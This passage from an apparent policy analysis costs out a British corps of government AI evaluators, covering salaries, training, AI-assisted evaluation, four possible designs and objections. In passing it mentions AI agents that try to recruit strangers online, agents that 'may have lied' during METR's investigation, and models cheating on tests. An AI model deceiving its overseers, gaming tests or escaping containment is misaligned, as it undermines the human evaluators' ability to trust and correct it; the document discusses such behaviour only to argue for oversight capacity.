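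The AI Security Institute's pay scale is a reasonable basis for the salaries, and it was unchanged in the institute's advertisement *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, open until 6 September 2026. The estimate below includes employer pension contributions and puts corps members in the middle of level 3 for their first two years of service, level 4 for the next three and level 5 after that. For trainees, it uses the $53,000 a year (about £40,000 at $1.33 to the pound) that Graham and colleagues give for a master's student on a SMART scholarship.

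| Group | People | Cost each per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 100 | £40,000 | £4.0 million |
| Service years 1–2 | 100 | £81,500 | £8.2 million |
| Service years 3–5 | 150 | £103,700 | £15.6 million |
| Service years 6–10 | 75 | £127,900 | £9.6 million |

This comes to about £37 million a year once the corps reaches full size, before offices, support staff and other overheads. If these added as much to each salary as IFP allows at the American centre, the total would be about £56 million. That would still exclude most computing costs, and the scholarship figure is several years old. AISI's whole budget is about £66 million.

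The British government might be able to afford this. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that it promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026. That sum would pay for the full corps for about two years. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) also lists £18–20 million for a chip design academy, so the Treasury seems willing to fund specialist training in a narrow field.

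Scholarships would be a small part of the corps's cost. The government would spend about £6 million on them before the first evaluator started work. A two-year scholarship costs £80,000, and the average member in the middle case serves six and a half years, so training adds about £12,000 to the cost of each year's work. Raising an experienced engineer's salary by £12,000 instead would barely narrow the gap with what an AI company pays.

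Hiring on the open market would save the money spent on training, but experienced people cost more. If all 325 evaluators were at level 5, their pay and pensions would cost £42 million, compared with £33 million for the corps's serving staff. Even with scholarships included, the corps is about £4 million cheaper, but only because so many of its members are junior. A government might reasonably prefer 200 experienced evaluators to 325 mostly young ones.

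### Skills that go out of date during training

Much of what a student learned about elicitation on a two-year course starting in October 2024 would have been wrong by the time they finished in October 2026. They would probably have practised on hacking puzzles that the best models now solve easily, and would have learned little about containing an agent that tries to recruit strangers on the internet.

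Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of AI agents, explains in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) that earlier tests checked only the final answer, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Evaluators now have to examine every step, because an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake on the way.

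Statistics, network security, molecular biology and experimental design would have kept their value, so a sensible course would teach these first and leave current models until the end. At the pace AISI estimated in February, a graduate who had last done practical work a year earlier would already be well behind. One who had spent the second year as an apprentice at a testing institute would have been using the latest models until they qualified.

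Apprentices need supervisors. If AISI took 50 second-year trainees, it would have one for every two of its technical staff, who would get much less testing done. A corps at its full size of 325 could easily supervise 50. The early shortage of supervisors is a good reason to start with perhaps 15 or 20 entrants a year, although the corps would then grow even more slowly than in the model.

Apprenticeship also doesn't help an evaluator who qualified five years ago. AISI's five days of learning leave are enough for a conference but probably not for mastering a new testing method. Graham and colleagues estimate that boot camps, intensive courses that typically last six to ten weeks, cost between $19,000 and $55,000 per graduate, including participants' pay. Sending each of 325 evaluators on one every two years would cost between £2.3 million and £6.7 million a year and keep about 25 of them away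 from their jobs at any time.

Boot camps teach practical skills with little theory, so they are a good way to update evaluators who already know the theory but a poor way to train new ones. The institute would have to write its own courses, because commercial ones are unlikely to cover testing unreleased models. Retraining would also make the evaluators more attractive to AI companies, but that risk seems worth taking because evaluators with obsolete skills are of little use to the government.

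### AI systems that do evaluation work

AI agents already do some of the evaluators' work, including most of the transcript analysis in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. A transcript of two million tokens contains about 1.5 million words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute two and a half working weeks to read. The three investigators had many transcripts of that length and could not have done the investigation alone, so the agents did not replace people METR would otherwise have employed.

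People still have to check such agents, which made errors in METR's investigation and may have lied. If a government's own evaluators could not do this, it would have to trust one company's model to judge another company's models, or even the same company's.

The AISI team that advertised for a biological modeller expected to greatly expand the range and complexity of its evaluations within a year. It preferred but did not require experience of using AI tools to develop benchmarks and analyse data. The job includes finding out whether a protein that looks promising on a computer would work in a laboratory, which still requires somebody to run the experiment, even with AI tools.

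If evaluators spend half their time building tests, running them and reading transcripts, and AI tools cut that time by four fifths, 195 people could do the work of 325. The corps could then admit 30 trainees a year instead of 50. But it would need 325 people again if the number of tests rose by two thirds, which could easily happen if companies released models more often or AISI tested for more kinds of danger. The division of time is a guess, so this rough calculation shows only that the government might still need many evaluators even with very good tools.

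Automation could also make a corps harder to train. New evaluators learn to recognise cheating partly by reading transcripts, and that reading is probably the first task AI systems will mostly take over. The government would then need fewer juniors, but just as many people with the judgement that juniors used to gain from that reading. It might have to give trainees transcripts that an AI system had already checked, purely for practice.

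### Four designs

A government can build a partial corps. The training costs below use the same American figures, converted to pounds.

| Design | Law | Money for training | Access to models | First evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full corps with its own school | An act to create the corps, the school and the service obligation | About £20 million a year for 100 trainees, plus buildings | Downloadable models for teaching, unreleased ones for placements | Year 3 at the earliest |
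| Career structure around an existing institute | Changes to recruitment and pay rules | About £1 million a year for 50 recruits | The institute's existing agreements | Year 1 |
| Scholarships with guaranteed posts | Enforceable service contracts and protected posts | About £4 million a year for 100 students | Placements at the institute | Year 3 |
| Reserve of former staff | Job protection, lasting clearances and rules on conflicts of interest | Pay for days worked and refresher courses | Companies' consent, or a power to compel them | Year 1, if it starts with AISI's former staff |

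The full corps is the hardest to justify. Using an American military medical university as a model, Graham and colleagues estimated that a government digital academy would cost $268,000 per student each year. The medical university's buildings would cost about $800 million at 2020 prices. An AI school would need fewer laboratories than a medical one but a lot of computing. Graham and colleagues rated the academy "questionably effective" and high risk, because a new school would struggle to compete with established universities for students and staff.

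Professors might be even harder to find than money. When NSF (2024) studied the feasibility of AI scholarships, universities told it that hiring and keeping teaching staff was their main obstacle to expansion. A new university would also take years to open. The plan for the proposed Digital Service Academy covered seven years, with the first 500 students enrolling by the third year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A better model would be the small school at the Navy's reactor laboratory, which trains people for one employer in a six-month course.

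A career structure around an existing institute could begin almost at once. AISI could recruit a group of graduates each year, train them together for three months, and move them between the institute, the NCSC and the regulators. The recruits would have permanent jobs and a pay scale that rewarded technical skill. Graham and colleagues call this cohort hiring and estimate that the extra training would cost $18,000 to $36,000 per recruit. They expect it to work well for junior posts that an organisation fills every year, but not for very specialised ones. They also warn that managers may resist recruits they did not choose, unless a central fund pays for them.

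This design has no service obligation, so the institute would have to retain staff through good pay and interesting work. With 50 recruits a year, it could maintain 325 staff only if they stayed for an average of six and a half years. The design would also depend heavily on one institute, which ministers could reorganise. An independent scheme that served several public bodies would be safer but would take longer to agree.

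Scholarships would bring in people who might never have considered government. Scholarship programs can also adapt more quickly than a school. Stanford University's summary of an NSF funding call shows that NSF moved CyberCorps towards AI by changing what it asked universities to propose. Scholarships are weaker at guaranteeing a job. The U.S. Code requires the Pentagon's Cyber Service Academy to "prioritize the placement" of its graduates, but does not promise them a funded post.

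Other recruitment schemes have also struggled to place people in jobs. LawAI's *US Tech Force* reports that in the ten years before the Presidential Management Fellowship, a federal programme for graduates, closed, about half its finalists got no federal job. Agencies had to pay an $8,000 fee for each finalist they hired. To guarantee jobs for corps graduates, a government should reserve the money for their first five years of employment when it admits them, so that a later hiring freeze could not leave them without work.

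A reserve would recover some of the skill that the other designs lose. In the staffing model, 50 people leave each year once the corps reaches full size. If half of them joined a reserve for five years, it would have 125 members. The proposed National Reserve Digital Corps would have required members to work at least 38 days a year, according to The Well News' *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps*. At that minimum, 125 reservists would do the work of about 22 full-time staff.

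American law already allows the Tech Force Reserve that Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood propose in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Its members would work up to 130 days a year as special government employees and keep their private-sector jobs. They suggest $100 million for a Pentagon version, including pay and security clearances. LawAI recommends letting people who complete the Tech Force return to government without a new competition for up to three years. The same arrangement would suit former evaluators.

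The reserve's main difficulty is access to models. OpenAI would be unlikely to welcome an Anthropic employee testing its unreleased model for the government. The most useful reservists would therefore be those who had moved to universities, security companies or other public bodies, and there may not be many of them. Reservists would also need regular practice, because somebody who left three years ago might still know how to design a test but not how to get a new model to perform well on it.

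A career structure seems the best place to start, since scholarship students would need somewhere to serve and reservists would need somewhere to return to. None of the four designs would give evaluators the right to test a company's model. The EU needed a law for that, and a British or American corps would need one too.

### Objections to a corps

A fair criticism is that a corps would arrive too late. A government that began one in 2027 would have 50 evaluators in 2029 and the full 325 only in 2038, and frontier AI may be unrecognisable long before then. The government would also have to guess how many evaluators it would need. In 2024 NSF estimated that federal agencies would need to hire between 730 and 3,400 AI workers in 2028, depending on how fast the workforce grew. The federal government began cutting its workforce in 2025.

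AISI can keep hiring specialists while the corps trains their successors, so the government would not have to rely on the corps alone for evaluators. A government that never starts because training takes too long will still depend on the open market in 2038. If AI systems have taken over most evaluation by then, graduates who know statistics and network security could work elsewhere in government. The government would have lost a few million pounds a year in scholarships, or more if it had also built a university.

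The second objection is that training does little about pay. A corps member in their fifth year would earn about £90,000, less than half of what Anthropic was offering in London in 2025. A company could repay the member's £80,000 scholarship and recover the cost in less than a year. A service obligation can also make the problem worse. Graham and colleagues found signs that some managers underpaid or undervalued SMART graduates because the graduates could not leave, which led to friction and early departures.

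Defenders can answer that a corps has to compete for far fewer people at any one time, because most of its members would still owe service. It could concentrate its money on those who were free to leave. A bonus like the one the Navy pays its submarine department heads, about £30,000 a year, would cost £2.3 million a year for the corps's 75 longest-serving members. If the bonus doubled the share who stayed on, the corps would have 400 people and spend £4.5 million a year on bonuses, plus salaries for the extra 75. Nobody knows whether £30,000 would be enough. Salvador and colleagues put median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000, so the bonus would mainly persuade people who already wanted to stay.

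A corps could also make its members think alike. If they all learned to test models from the same few teachers, they might all overlook the same danger, just as France's boiler inspectors relied on the same short list of causes. AISI's current staff come from a much wider range of places.

The risk of shared blind spots is a strong argument against training all evaluators at one school, but a weaker one against scholarships at 20 universities. Hiring on the open market carries the same risk, since people who learned elicitation at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind may share those companies' blind spots. A government could keep a third of its evaluation posts for people from outside the corps, and ask a team that had not designed a test to look for what it missed. People with a different background would be more likely to notice a team's mistakes than the team itself would.

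Finally, the government would be training people for the AI companies. In the middle case, 35 of each year's 50 recruits leave after five years' service, just as they are becoming very useful. Many would presumably join the companies whose models they had tested, and some might have softened their reports near the end of their service.

Evaluators who left for AI companies would still have given the government five years' work each. Pentagon managers told Graham and colleagues that they benefited from SMART graduates even when turnover was high. Former evaluators could also improve the companies' own testing, which would help the public if it led to safer models. A more serious problem is that the prospect of a company job could affect evaluators' judgement while they are still in government. A corps could move members off work involving likely employers for their last six months, and bar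 them from joining a company for a year after testing its models. These rules would make the corps less attractive to recruits, so it would probably have to pay members during the year they were barred.
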